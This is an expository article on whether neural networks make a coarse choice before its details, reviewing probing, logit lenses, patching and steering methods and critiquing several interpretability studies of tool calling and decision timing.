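# Commit-then-specify accounts of how neural networks decide

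## The claim that a network decides first and fills in details later

A commit-then-specify account is a claim that a neural network first makes a coarse choice, usually between two options, and then works out the details of the chosen option. The term is not established, and researchers who make such claims use several words for the pattern. "Decide" here means only that some internal state of the network fixes which kind of output follows, without implying deliberation or awareness.

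Suppose an assistant built on a large language model has a prompt that lists tools such as get_weather, get_stock_price and send_email, and a user writes "What is the weather in Tokyo?" The assistant has to produce either a plain reply or a tool call, which needs a tool (get_weather) and arguments (the city, Tokyo). Whether to call a tool at all is the coarse label, and the exact call is the fine label. The fine label determines the coarse one, because any call to get_weather is a tool call, but the coarse label doesn't determine which tool is called. In a commit-then-specify account of this case, "call something" is in place before "call get_weather", and the network computes the second from the first.

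Some models make the coarse choice easy to observe. Gong, Han and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Agentic LLMs Decide to Call Tools?*, worked mainly with Qwen3-8B, an open-weight model that starts every tool call with one special marker. The first token of the response therefore shows whether the model is calling a tool, and later tokens give the tool's name and arguments. But the format requires this order, so we can only learn what the network worked out first by looking inside it.

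### Inside one forward pass

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers. The vectors then go through a stack of layers (36 in Qwen3-8B). One trip through the stack is called a forward pass and ends in a prediction of the next token.

Each layer has two blocks. The attention block brings in information from earlier tokens, and the feed-forward block transforms each token's vector separately. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Locate, Steer, and Improve*, a survey of methods for studying model internals, write the update at layer l as follows, leaving out the steps that rescale the vector:

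x_mid = x_l + attention(x_l)

x_(l+1) = x_mid + feedforward(x_mid)

Both blocks add to the vector rather than replace it. The running total is called the residual stream, and its value for one token after a given layer is called a hidden state. In the example, attention can carry information from "weather", "Tokyo" and the tool descriptions to the last token of the prompt, where the model predicts the first token of its answer.

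After the last layer, the model multiplies the hidden state by the unembedding matrix, which gives every token in the vocabulary a score called a logit. A higher logit means a more probable token. If the model always writes the top-scoring token, the coarse choice in the example depends only on whether the tool-call marker has the highest logit.

### Reading and editing hidden states

A probe is a simple classifier trained to predict a label from a network's hidden states. In *Therefore I am. I Think*, Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026) trained one to predict the label "tool" or "no tool". It multiplies the hidden state by a learned list of weights and converts the result into a probability. The usual score for a two-way probe is AUC (also AUROC), the chance that the probe ranks a random "tool" case above a random "no tool" case. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.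 Wong, Nouwen and Gatt (2026), in *When Models Decide and When They Bind*, chose AUC because their multiple-choice data had three wrong options for every right one, so a probe that always answered "wrong" would have been 75% accurate. As the survey *Mechanistic Interpretability for Large Language Model Alignment* (2026) explains, even a probe with a high score may be reading information that the network does not use.

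The logit lens, which needs no training, applies the model's own final rescaling step and unembedding matrix to a middle layer's hidden state, as if the network had stopped there, and returns a ranking of next tokens. This raw reading is unreliable because middle layers may encode things differently from the last one. The tuned lens therefore first applies a learned correction for each layer, written A_l·h + b_l in *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* (Gupta, Yeung and colleagues, 2026), which is trained to bring the lens's prediction close to the final layer's. At the last token of the weather prompt, a lens shows how high the tool-call marker ranks at layer 10 or layer 20, but it is poorly suited to tracking the tool's name there, since the name is not the next token. *Tool Calling is Linearly Readable and Steerable in Language Models* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) avoided a similar difficulty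 in its synthetic tests by supplying the opening of the call, so that the model's next words had to be a tool name. Because the model then no longer decides whether to call a tool, those tests can't compare when it makes that decision with when it chooses which tool to call.

The remaining methods change the hidden state and observe the effect on the output. Activation patching copies part of the hidden state from one run into another. Gong and colleagues built pairs of coding prompts that differ in a single verb, such as "write" (the model calls a tool) and "discuss" (it answers in text). When they copied the layer-24 state at the last prompt token from the "write" run into the "discuss" run, the model opened a tool call on every held-out pair. They had kept only pairs that showed this contrast, so the result covers only clear-cut cases.

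Steering adds a chosen direction v to the hidden state, so h becomes h + αv, where α sets the strength. Gong and colleagues set v to the average difference between the "write" and "discuss" states. Adding v raised the share of "discuss" prompts that opened a tool call from none to all, and subtracting it lowered the share of "write" prompts that did so from all to none. Ablation removes a component or sets its output to zero. In the same model, zeroing five internal features that suppress calling made 25.5% of "discuss" prompts open a call. Gong and colleagues did not evaluate whether the calls named a suitable tool or had valid arguments.

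### Order, dependence and persistence

The claim has three parts, and they can come apart.

Order means that the network makes the coarse choice at an earlier layer than the detailed one. Testing this requires an onset layer for each label, which is the first layer at which a chosen measure, such as a probe's AUC or a token's rank under a lens, passes a chosen threshold. If the choice of whether to call a tool has its onset at layer 14 and the choice of which tool has its onset at layer 22, the result supports order. If the onsets are reversed, order fails. This could plausibly happen if the network first compares the request with each tool description, then opens a call because one of them fits.

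Dependence means that the network computes the details from the coarse choice. Testing this requires editing hidden states, because reading them can't show it. Suppose the model is heading for a plain reply to the Tokyo question. A researcher patches in the "call" state from a run about Apple's stock price, at a layer after the coarse onset and before the fine one. If the later layers then settle on get_weather, they have combined the new coarse state with the current request, as dependence predicts. If they settle on get_stock_price, the patched state already specified the tool, so it wasn't just a coarse choice. A second test is to erase the "call" state. If get_weather still forms just as strongly in the late layers, the network was computing the tool separately, and dependence is false.

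The reading has to happen at that same token, before the model writes anything, because every later forward pass can read the marker or the tool's name as ordinary text once it is written. Wu and colleagues met this problem when they steered models from one tool to another. After some successful switches, the arguments changed to suit the new tool, so that a translation request steered to a music tool produced "hello" as the song. But supplying the new tool's name without steering produced similar changes, so the arguments may have followed the written name rather than a hidden choice.

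Esakkiraja and colleagues give a more vivid example with the same weakness. A user asks for the song "Baby Shark", and the only available tool is set_volume. Without steering, Qwen3-4B replies that it can't play music. When steered towards calling a tool, it reasons its way to setting the volume to 100. The details do seem fitted to a forced choice, but the model worked them out over many tokens of written reasoning, with the steering vector on throughout.

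Persistence means that later layers do not reverse the coarse choice. One way to measure it comes from *When Does Depth Help?* (2026), a study of networks that classify rows of tables. Its "stabilization depth" for an input is the earliest layer from which the predicted class stays equal to the final one:

s = min{ l : prediction at layer k = final prediction, for all k ≥ l }

Every input has such a layer, even one whose prediction flips at the end, where s is the last layer. Persistence after s is therefore true by definition. To test persistence, researchers need to identify the onset layer by some other measure and then count reversals. Suppose the call probe passes its threshold at layer 14. If the reading there matches the eventual output in nearly all runs, that supports persistence, while frequent flips refute it. Gupta and colleagues found many flips in ordinary next-word prediction.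 In the model Pythia-6.9B, the first layer's top prediction was mostly one of the ten most common tokens, and the model had replaced about 80% of those predictions by the final layer.

A study can therefore establish order and nothing else. The onsets above, layer 14 for whether to call a tool and layer 22 for which tool, would also appear in a network that computes the two independently and needs fewer layers for the first. They would also appear in a network where layer 14 holds a first guess based on the wording of the request and layer 20 overwrites it in a third of cases, provided the probe's threshold is lenient enough to count the guess. Or neither label may have come first, and the probes may have detected the coarse label earlier only because it is easier to read than the fine label nested inside it.

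### Four clocks

"First" needs a clock, and the literature uses at least four. The commit-then-specify claim concerns depth, the layer number within one forward pass.

Commitment can also be timed by position in the written text. Esakkiraja and colleagues decoded the tool decision just before the model's first reasoning token, with an AUROC above 0.90 for both models on both benchmarks. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Does a Language Model Commit?*, gave Qwen3-4B small arithmetic questions with a yes-or-no verdict at the end of a short response. They found that the model's preference had stabilized on average 17 to 31 tokens before the verdict became readable. These results bear on whether written reasoning contributes to the decision. They don't show whether the decision forms in earlier layers than its details, because the model runs all its layers for every token. A decision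 that exists before the first reasoning token may have formed in the same layers as its details.

Diffusion image generators start from noise and remove it over many steps, and several studies find that coarse features settle before fine ones. *A Phase Transition in Diffusion Models Reveals the Hierarchical Nature of Data* (2024) tests this by adding noise to a finished image and letting the generator clean it up again. A little noise changes only fine details, but the class of the image changes suddenly at one characteristic noise level. In the same kind of test on Stable Diffusion 2.1, *Critical windows* (2024) started from a picture of a brightly coloured car in an empty street. It took more noise to change the background than the car's colour, which suggests that the generator settles size and background before colour. *TIDE* (2025) likewise places the sharpest internal change at the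 step when contours form. Again, the whole network runs at each step, so the order of steps isn't an order of layers.

The phrase "coarse first" can be used loosely, as with diffusion models for text. In *Measuring Temporal Linguistic Emergence in Diffusion Language Models* (2026), probes recovered a word's part of speech about 58% of the time at the start of denoising and 60% at the end, compared with 13% and 16% for the exact word. The part of speech was far easier to recover throughout, but accuracy for both barely rose during denoising.

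The fourth timescale is training. *Developmental approach reveals the statistical learning of Neural Language Models* (2026) follows a transformer through 150,000 training steps on an artificial grammar. By step 24,000, the model had separated the broadest word categories but had no structure within them. Another study of training, *How a Bilingual LM Becomes Bilingual* (2025), reports the opposite order, with features for single tokens appearing before features for concepts. Whichever order is typical, the order in which a network learns need not match the order in which it computes after training. A network could learn broad categories before narrow ones and still compute both in the same layer.

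### A choice of the model or a property of the request

A probe that predicts a tool call from an early layer may be detecting the prompt's topic rather than a decision. For example, requests about the weather usually lead to calls, so any hidden state that records the topic will predict the call, whether or not the network has decided to make it yet.

Wu and colleagues checked for this with a sentence encoder, a separate text model that was given only the user's request. On a standard benchmark, it identified the required tool about as well as the assistant's hidden states did. Being able to read the tool from the hidden states was therefore weak evidence that the assistant had chosen it. Steering between tools that share a topic gave better evidence. Among airline tools, steering switched the call in 52% of pairs on Gemma 3 4B and 44% on Qwen 3 4B.

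What a prompt calls for and what a model chooses can differ widely. In *Model-Adaptive Tool Necessity Reveals the Knowing-Doing Gap in LLM Tool Use*, Cheng, Fan and colleagues (2026) had four models answer each question ten times without tools, and counted a tool as necessary for a model if it failed at least once. They then offered the tools and recorded whether each model called them. Necessity and action disagreed on 26.5% to 54.0% of arithmetic problems, depending on the model, and on 30.8% to 41.8% of factual questions. Separate probes could often detect whether a tool was needed and whether the model called it, but in the late layers at the last tokens the two probes relied on nearly perpendicular directions. If a study labels its prompts by need and finds an early signal, that signal shows when the problem's difficulty becomes readable, and the decision could begin many layers later.

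The probe's label should therefore be what the model did, and the informative prompts are those where the obvious property of the request suggests the opposite. Even with Gong and colleagues' matched pairs, a probe could simply detect the verb. The evidence tying the layer-24 state to the call is their patching result.

### What studies mean by "commit"

Papers that report commitment often measure different things. Zhang and colleagues, who timed the yes-or-no verdicts, count a model as committed when it favors its eventual answer by a set margin and its preference does not flip again before the answer appears. This criterion is persistence, timed by position in the text, and researchers can check it only after the answer has appeared.

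Vaithinathan Aravindan and Kejriwal (2026), in *The Hard Decision Layer*, define the decision as a jump in rank. They apply the logit lens to multiple-choice questions and pick the layer where the rank of the model's final answer improves most, on average over many questions. For their Qwen model this is layer 25, where the accuracy of the lens reading rises from 0.26 to 0.87 on one set of common-sense questions. The top-ranked option can still change after the jump. In their Llama model, on a harder set, the final answer had an average rank of 1.97 out of four just after the jump, so another option still ranked first for many questions.

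Jacopin (2026) uses the strongest sense of commitment in *What Is the Minimum Architecture for Prolepsis?*, a study of how two small models choose rhymes and recall facts. "Prolepsis" is his name for a commitment that forms early, that particular attention heads carry to the output, and that no later layer reverses even when it is wrong. In a July 2026 revision, he kept the definition but limited his claims to the models he had tested and downgraded a proposed minimum depth to a hypothesis.

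Wong and colleagues come closest to defining "commit" so that the later step depends on the commitment. In their account, a model commits to the winning option and then uses that option to find the letter it has to print. But the letter is just another name for the option, so it adds no detail to the choice, whereas get_weather adds detail to "call a tool" by specifying which tool.

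## Why a coarse choice can look earlier when there are no stages

Any call to get_weather is a tool call, so a probe can get the coarse label right even when it can only roughly predict the fine one. This gives the coarse label an advantage in any layer-by-layer comparison, so it can appear earlier even in a network without stages. The derivation below has no published source, but it uses only the definitions and a little algebra.

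Call the coarse label C and the fine label F. Because F determines C, some function g turns every fine label into its coarse one: C = g(F). Suppose a probe identifies F with accuracy a at some layer. Applying g to its answers gives a probe for C. The new probe is right whenever the original is right, and also when the original merely confuses one tool with another. Its accuracy is therefore at least a, and at every layer

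best coarse accuracy ≥ best fine accuracy

If both labels have the same raw-accuracy threshold, the best coarse probe can never reach it later than the best fine probe, whatever the network does. Finding that the coarse label came first is therefore not evidence that the network decided it first.

The word "best" matters here because a separately trained linear probe for C can do worse than the merged one. Suppose four outcomes sit at the corners of a square and the coarse label pairs opposite corners. A linear probe can pick out each corner, but no straight line separates the two pairs. Linear probes would then make the fine label look earlier, which is just as misleading. Merging the fine probe's answers avoids this. *The Advantage of Fine-Grained Training* (2025), which compares networks trained on broad classes with networks trained on their subclasses, merges answers by adding the predicted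 probabilities within each class. Adding can change the answer. If a probe gives a plain reply 0.4 and two tools 0.3 each, its top fine answer is the plain reply, but its merged answer is to call a tool, with a total of 0.6.

### Eight tools and one process

Suppose an assistant has eight tools, one that reads and one that writes for each of four services (email, calendar, files and payments), and it calls all eight equally often. The fine label is the exact tool. The coarse label is "read" or "write", each covering four tools.

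Now take a network with no stages. At each layer, the hidden state points to the right tool with probability p and otherwise to one of the eight at random, and p rises with depth. A random pick names the right tool one time in eight and the right group one time in two, so

fine accuracy = p + (1 − p)/8

coarse accuracy = p + (1 − p)/2

At p = 0.6, the value for the fine choice is 0.65 and the value for the coarse choice is 0.80. A researcher using a threshold of 0.8 would record the onset of the coarse choice here, but would not record the onset of the fine choice until p was about 0.77. If p rose evenly from 0 to 1 over 36 layers, the two onsets would fall at layers 22 and 28. One process produces both curves, even though the six-layer gap between the onsets looks like a stage.

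The obvious repair is to correct for chance:

corrected accuracy = (accuracy − chance)/(1 − chance)

Correcting for chance, which is 1/8 for the tool and 1/2 for the group, makes both curves equal p at every layer, so the gap disappears. Using AUC also removes the gap in this example, because AUC is (1 + p)/2 both for a probe that separates reading from writing and for one that separates a single tool from the other seven. Studies that report AUC for both labels are therefore less prone to this artefact than studies that report raw accuracy, although the two curves match exactly here only because the errors are uniform.

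### Splitting the information

A better test of order splits what the hidden state reveals into two parts. The mutual information I(h;F) is the number of bits by which knowing the hidden state h reduces uncertainty about F. Because F determines C, the chain rule of information theory gives

I(h;F) = I(h;C) + I(h;F|C)

I(h;C) is the information h carries about the group. I(h;F|C) is the within-group information, or what h adds about the tool once the group is known. With eight equally common tools, the group information can reach H(C) = 1 bit and the within-group information 2 bits. Order means that at some layer the group information is close to H(C) while the within-group information is still near zero.

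| What the layer holds | Fine accuracy | Coarse accuracy | Group information (of 1 bit) | Within-group information (of 2 bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No stages, p = 0.6 | 0.65 | 0.80 | 0.28 | 0.81 |
| No stages, p = 1/7 | 0.25 | 0.57 | 0.01 | 0.07 |
| Group settled, service open | 0.25 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| Service settled, group open | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.00 | 2.00 |

At p = 0.6, where the 0.8 threshold put the coarse choice first, the layer holds 28% of the group information and 40% of the within-group information, so the within-group choice is, if anything, further along. True staging would produce coarse accuracy near 1 and fine accuracy near 1/4, since the probe would have to guess among four tools. An unstaged network with the same fine accuracy gets the group right only 57% of the time.

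The last row has the reverse order, in which the state shows that the request concerns email but not whether to read or write. Raw accuracy is 0.50 for both labels, so the reversal would not show up in it.

Strict mutual information can't date anything in a real network. If the model always writes its top-scoring token, the prompt fixes the output, and the hidden states of all the prompt's tokens already contain the full answer before the first layer. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, make the same point with encryption. An encrypted message has as much mutual information with the sender's plans as the plain text has, though nobody can read the plans from it without a great deal of computation. Their alternative measures information relative to a family V of allowed predictors, such as all linear probes. The remaining uncertainty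 about Y given X is the lowest average loss that any predictor f in the family can reach:

H_V(Y|X) = inf over f in V of E[−log f[X](Y)]

Usable information is the drop in this quantity when the predictor is given X. Unlike mutual information, it can grow as a network computes, so we can meaningfully ask at which layer it appears.

In *Conditional probing*, Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021) extended the idea to information beyond a baseline. They trained one probe on the baseline alone and another on the baseline plus the hidden state, then subtracted the first score from the second. Their baseline was the word's embedding, which is its vector before any layer has processed the context. With the coarse label as the baseline, the same procedure estimates the within-group information.

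Conditioning of this kind can change which layers seem to hold information. In the language model RoBERTa, information about parts of speech appeared to fade in the later layers, but the information not already in the word's embedding lasted much deeper. For named entities and sentiment, conditioning made no difference.

Hewitt and colleagues also scored a coarse set of 17 part-of-speech tags and a finer set that mostly subdivides it. In ELMo, an older model with two layers that process context, the gain over the word's embedding was 0.20 bits at the first layer and 0.16 at the second, for both tag sets. Nearly all the information that context added therefore seems to concern the coarse tag. The word's form may already supply the rest. For example, "walks" is either a plural noun or a third-person verb, so context is needed only to tell whether it is a noun or a verb. In such cases, some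 of the detail may be available before the coarse label.

The chain rule holds exactly for mutual information but can fail for usable information. In the square with paired corners, linear probes extract 2 bits about the corner, none about the pair, and 1 bit about the corner once they have the pair as an input. The parts add up to 1 bit instead of 2. Researchers can avoid the mismatch by training a single fine probe and splitting its loss. If q is the probability the probe assigns, and q(C|h) is the sum over the tools in the correct group, then for every example

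−log q(F|h) = −log q(C|h) − log q(F|C,h)

This identity holds for any probe. It puts the group and within-group scores on the same scale, and both come from one classifier and one set of training data. However, the group score may understate the group information, because a probe trained only on the coarse label might recover more of it.

### What correcting for chance leaves in place

Suppose the centres of two groups of tools lie four standard deviations apart, while two tools within a group lie only one apart. The best linear probe separates the groups 98% of the time and the two tools 69% of the time. Chance is 1/2 for both, so the chance-corrected scores are 0.95 and 0.38. Both labels may still have entered the hidden state at the same layer, with a larger separation between the groups than between the tools. The chain-rule test helps because it requires within-group information to be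 almost absent, but it can't rule out details too weak for the probe to detect.

Distance alone does not determine how readable a label is, either. *Do LLMs differentiate linguistic traits internally?* (2026) reports that in Gemma-3-1B, the average distance between sentence categories grew from the early to the middle layers, while probe accuracy generally declined.

In the same model, the label could be predicted from the wording alone. The probe was most accurate (0.85) on the input embeddings, before any layer had run, and was close to chance at the last layer. The usual definition would therefore put the onset at layer 0, where the network has decided nothing. Coarse labels are probably more exposed to this problem than fine ones, because requests for write actions tend to contain verbs such as "send" and "delete", whichever service they concern.

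Probes can even detect properties that were no help in training. *Probing Classifiers*, Belinkov's (2021) review of the method, describes an experiment in which probes could learn to predict a property from a model's hidden states even though that property never varied in the model's training data.

Training data for the probes is another source of bias. With 800 prompts, the read-or-write probe has 400 examples of each class, while the eight-way probe has 100 of each and more weights to fit. Belinkov notes that researchers have paid little attention to how the size and make-up of probing data affect results. The effect can differ between labels. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) could cut the training data for parts of speech without losing much accuracy, but similar cuts lowered accuracy considerably when the probe had to find grammatical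 links between words.

*Measuring Temporal Linguistic Emergence in Diffusion Language Models* reports an extreme case, in which part of speech was far easier to recover than the exact word. The word probe had 3,428 candidate words on average, and about a third of the test words never occurred in its training data, so it couldn't have scored above roughly 67% even with perfect hidden states. The paper treats the gap only as a ranking, and nesting nearly guarantees even that ranking, because most words have one usual part of speech.

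Choosing a layer by its probe score can make noise look like an effect. Suppose the hidden states contain nothing about the group and the test set has 100 prompts, half from each group. A probe will score 60% or more about 3% of the time. Over 36 layers, the chance of at least one such score would be about 65% if the layers were independent. Neighbouring layers are very similar, which lowers that figure, but the best of many noisy scores is still too high on average.

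Correcting for chance makes lucky scores a bigger problem for the coarse label. A raw accuracy of 0.60 on two groups becomes 0.2 after correction. To reach the same 0.2, an eight-way probe would need a raw accuracy of 0.30, which almost never happens by luck on 100 prompts. If a researcher records the first layer to cross a low threshold, the coarse label will cross first by accident more often than the eight-way label.

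For this reason, *One Mistake, Three Layers* (2026) looks for an onset that persists across layers instead of picking the peak. It also acknowledges a result that the first threshold crossing is a biased estimate, and that change-point detection would be better. It interprets an onset as showing what a fixed readout can recover, not when the information first exists.

### Controls

Testing on held-out prompts guards against memorization, but a random split isn't enough when many prompts share a template. In *Why2Speak*, Mendi and Bent (2026) studied a Qwen3-8B assistant that follows a group conversation and decides whether to speak or stay silent. Many of their silent examples came from ordinary background dialogue, while the speaking examples came from specially built scenarios. A probe could have learned to tell the two kinds of conversation apart, so they also trained and tested within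 one kind of scenario at a time.

A probe's failure on new prompts is harder to interpret. Zhang and colleagues, who timed yes-or-no verdicts, could read the model's preference well with one probe trained on several prompt formats together, but accuracy fell when they left one format out of training and tested on it. They conclude that the information was still there, but along a different direction in the hidden state. A probe that fails to transfer can therefore make an onset look too late.

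A word-count baseline is a classifier that uses only the prompt's text, usually as TF-IDF scores, which count words and give rare ones more weight. *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models* (2026) compared probes with this baseline on 24 combinations of model and question set. In 12 of them, the probe at the onset layer did no better than the baseline. Nine of those 12 were among the 11 combinations that tested factual recall, where the average onset came at about 7% of the network's depth. The prompt's wording is enough to explain most of those very early onsets.

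Mendi and Bent show that comparing a probe with a text baseline can support a claim as well as undermine one. Just before the assistant began its written reasoning, a probe predicted the decision with an AUROC of 0.66, barely above the text baseline's 0.63. After they fine-tuned the model to answer directly, the probe's AUROC at the prompt rose to 0.997, against 0.62 for the text baseline, so word counts alone can't explain the second result.

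Chance correction should use the score of probes trained on shuffled labels, because that score can be higher than nominal chance. Mendi and Bent also trained a five-way probe on the kind of help each conversation needed. Chance was 0.20, but probes trained on shuffled labels scored about 0.29. The real probe's score fell from 0.51 before the reasoning to 0.34 at the end of it, only slightly above the shuffled-label score.

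Hewitt and Liang's control tasks are a stricter version. They assign each word a random label and keep it fixed wherever the word occurs, so a probe can succeed only by recognizing words and memorizing their labels. The probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control. On parts of speech, a linear probe scored 97.2% on the real task and 71.2% on the control, for a selectivity of 26.0. A small neural network probe scored 97.3% and 92.8%, for a selectivity of only 4.5.

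The linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0). The first layer's small lead in accuracy may only mean that words are easier to recognize there. A difference of a few points between coarse and fine probes could have a similar cause.

*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that fixed random labels make an unnatural task. "Love" can be a noun or a verb in English, but it always has the same label in the control task, so the best strategy is to memorize. The paper instead proposes comparing the information in the hidden state before and after deliberately simplifying it. Belinkov reports later work that found the two approaches nearly equivalent. In his view, a more practical limit is that control tasks suit properties of words and are hard to extend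 to whole sentences. This limit matters for tool decisions because they depend on the whole request.

A simple adaptation for nested labels is to keep the fine labels and shuffle the groups. Eight tools can be split into two groups of four in 35 ways, and only one of these separates "read" from "write". In the network without stages, all 35 groupings give a coarse accuracy of 0.80 at p = 0.6. In a network that has decided only between "read" and "write", the real grouping gives 1.00 and the other 34 give either 0.75 or 0.50. If arbitrary groups cross the threshold as early as the real ones, the coarse label crosses before the fine one because of nesting.

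The most direct control is to vary the coarse and fine labels independently. The eight tools allow this because both "read" and "write" occur with every service. A researcher can probe for "read or write" and for "email or calendar" with equal chance levels and equal training data, so the setup itself doesn't make either label appear earlier. Studies of multiple-choice questions can do something similar by changing which letter stands for which option.

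Whether to call a tool is harder to separate from which tool to call, because a plain reply uses no tool. The closest substitute is to label each request with the tool its topic suggests, and to include requests on every topic that need only a plain reply, such as "What does get_weather return?" The call label and the topic label can then vary independently, but the topic label describes the request rather than the tool the model chooses.

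## Evidence from classifiers trained on hidden states

To support the claim that a network commits before it specifies, a probe study should read a coarse and a fine label from the same token in the same forward pass. Bianco and Shiller (2026), in *Beyond Behavioural Trade-Offs*, did this with Gemma-2-9B-it, an open-weight Google model with 42 layers. Their prompts tell the model to score as many points as it can in a game where it picks 1, 2 or 3 and scores that many. The prompts also say either that picking 3 brings momentary pain or that picking 2 brings momentary pleasure, with the intensity given as a number from 1 to 10 or in words such as "mild" and "excruciating". Pain or pleasure is the coarse label, and intensity is the fine label.

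Bianco and Shiller trained linear probes at the last prompt token in layers 0 to 15. They scored the probes for pain versus pleasure by AUC. They scored those for numerical intensity by R², the share of the variation in intensity that the predictions account for, and those for worded intensity by Spearman's ρ, which measures how well the predicted ranking matches the true one. The table gives the best score for each label, with its layer in brackets.

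| Where the probe reads | Pain or pleasure (AUC) | Numerical pain (R²) | Numerical pleasure (R²) | Worded pain (ρ) | Worded pleasure (ρ) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Residual stream after the layer | 1.00 (0) | 0.652 (10) | 0.641 (12) | 0.714 (1) | 0.833 (14) |
| Attention output | 1.00 (0) | 0.800 (15) | 0.825 (10) | 0.738 (3) | 0.857 (9) |
| Feed-forward output | 1.00 (1) | 0.696 (10) | 0.808 (10) | 0.738 (1) | 0.833 (13) |

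Classifiers trained on hidden states separate pain from pleasure perfectly by layer 0 or 1, but predict numerical intensity best between layers 10 and 15. A commit-then-specify account predicts this order. Nested labels alone don't explain the gap between layers, because the intensity scores for pain and pleasure are separate.

However, the bracketed layers are not comparable. AUC can't exceed 1, so the best layer for pain versus pleasure is the first to reach that maximum. R² never reaches its maximum here, so the best layer for intensity is where the score peaks, and a much earlier layer may have scored almost as well. For numerical pain, the attention output peaks at layer 15, the last one analysed, so the true peak may be in a later layer.

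Pain intensity expressed in words doesn't fit the pattern. Classifier accuracy for it peaks at layers 1 to 3, almost as early as for the coarse label. Bianco and Shiller suggest that early layers can rank the intensity labels from surface cues in words like "mild" and "excruciating". If so, surface cues could also explain why classifiers can distinguish "pain" from "pleasure" at layer 0.

The scores also rest on very few prompts. All the rank correlations in the table are values that eight items can produce, which is consistent with one prompt for each of the eight intensity labels. With eight items, ρ can only change in steps of about 0.024, so 0.714 and 0.738 are adjacent possible values. Picking the best of 16 layers on such a coarse scale gives weak evidence of where worded intensity forms.

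Bianco and Shiller scored each probe on the same prompts they trained it on, and they do not claim that the probes generalize. Their templates yield 36 distinct prompts, while a hidden state in this model has 3,584 numbers. With so many more dimensions than examples, a linear classifier can usually separate the examples perfectly, even if the labels are random. An AUC of 1.00 on the training prompts is therefore almost guaranteed.

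The probes would probably pass a held-out test too, but only because every pain prompt contains the word "pain" where the pleasure prompts have "pleasure". One attention block is enough to carry that difference to the last token.

To test how much wording alone could predict, Bianco and Shiller trained a baseline on counts of single words and word pairs. Its AUC was 0.259, worse than guessing, or 0.741 after they swapped the two labels. They report that the hidden-state probes performed much better than this, but they acknowledge that surface cues could produce the early separation.

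Both figures are oddly low. Counting the word "pain" is enough to sort these prompts perfectly, so a baseline trained and scored on the same prompts should reach 1.00. It should certainly not fall below 0.5, the AUC of a classifier that ignores its input. The paper doesn't explain the result. Perhaps the baseline, unlike the probes, was tested on held-out examples, which can push an AUC below 0.5 when examples are few, or perhaps its vocabulary lacked the two words. In any case, a classifier could score above 0.741 from the wording alone, and the probes have not been shown to do better than reading the prompt.

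### Stated in the prompt or chosen by the model

Better probes would not fix the main problem, which is that the model never chooses between pain and pleasure. It chooses a digit. Before probing, Bianco and Shiller sampled 50 answers at each intensity and 50 more with no feeling attached:

| Condition | Picked 2 | Picked 3 |
|---|---|---|
| No feeling | 0 of 50 | 50 of 50 |
| Numerical pain | 494 of 500 | 0 of 500 |
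| Worded pain | 393 of 400 | 2 of 400 |
| Numerical pleasure | 486 of 500 | 4 of 500 |
| Worded pleasure | 1 of 400 | 397 of 400 |

When intensities are given as numbers, the model picks option 2 for both pain and pleasure, even though the coarse label (pain or pleasure) differs. For pleasure, the decision changes when words replace the numbers, although the coarse label stays the same. The model avoids option 3 at every level of pain, so the fine label, intensity, hardly affects the decision. The model therefore decides neither the coarse label nor the fine one.

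Bianco and Shiller tested whether the pain–pleasure direction influences the digit. They measured the margin, the logit of "2" minus the logit of "3", which was 1.25 before the intervention. They took the average difference between pleasure and pain states, scaled it to length 1, multiplied it by a strength ε, and added it to the last token's hidden state after layer 15. Between ε = −2 and ε = 2, the margin barely changed. At ε = 200 it rose by 0.94, and at ε = −200 it fell by 1.56, just enough to make "3" the preferred digit.

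As a check on the method, they also steered along the direction that separates "2" from "3" in the unembedding matrix, and the same strengths moved the margin by +49.8 and −59.2. The pain–pleasure direction had about 2 or 3% of that effect. Its effect also reversed at layer 13, where adding the pleasure direction lowered the margin by 0.69. The most sensitive site was the attention output at layer 14, with shifts of +2.00 and −2.19.

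Patching had even less effect. When Bianco and Shiller overwrote the entire layer-15 state with the average pleasure or pain state, the margin did not change. Removing only the pain–pleasure component lowered it by 0.125. They think several components may share the information, and that averages are poor donors because they don't match each prompt's intensity and wording. Layer 15 may also be too early. Another 26 layers follow it, although they call layers 14 and 15 late, and attention in each of those 26 can read "pain" or "pleasure" again from the earlier tokens.

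The study therefore gives weak support for order and none for the other two parts. To test dependence, the researchers would have had to swap pain for pleasure in the hidden state and check the effect on the intensity reading. To test persistence, they would have needed scores from the remaining layers and a coarse label that the model can reverse, which it can't do with a word in the prompt.

### A detail that is readable before the decision

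A label that describes the input can also produce the opposite order. Mendi and Bent built their group-chat assistant's scenarios around five kinds of gap the assistant could fill: a factual error, an undefined concept, missing data, a missing source, or points that need drawing together. The kind of gap roughly determines what contribution would be useful, so it looks like a fine-grained label under the coarse label "speak".

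The five-way probe showed that this label was readable before the model's written reasoning but almost unreadable by the end of it. By contrast, the AUROC for the decision to speak was between 0.64 and 0.68 a quarter, half and three-quarters of the way through the reasoning, about the same as the text baseline, and rose to 0.976 at the end.

Mendi and Bent interpret the early signal as showing that the model has registered what kind of situation it is in, and they think it then uses the reasoning to turn that assessment into an action. The kind of gap is a property of the input, since its label comes from the scenario behind each conversation and doesn't depend on anything the model does. They therefore don't conclude that the detail comes first and the decision last, although the results look that way at face value.

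The result is also weak evidence against commit-then-specify, because a model could detect a factual error, decide to speak, and only then determine what to say about it.

The gap named in the model's reasoning would be a fairer fine-grained label. Mendi and Bent used GPT-5 to extract it and found 89 cases where it differed from the scenario's label. Before the reasoning, the probe's prediction matched the model's label in 26% of these cases and the scenario's in 35%, a difference that could be due to chance. At the end of the reasoning, it matched the model's label in 40% and the scenario's in 20%. The model's choice of detail seems to become readable during the reasoning, as its decision does, but the data don't show which comes first.

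These labels are also noisy. Two people who sorted 120 reasoning texts into the same categories agreed on only 38% of them. A probe at the end of the reasoning may only recover what the model has already written, a problem that Mendi and Bent raise for all probes at that position. This could also affect the 0.976 for the decision, since reasoning often ends with a recommendation.

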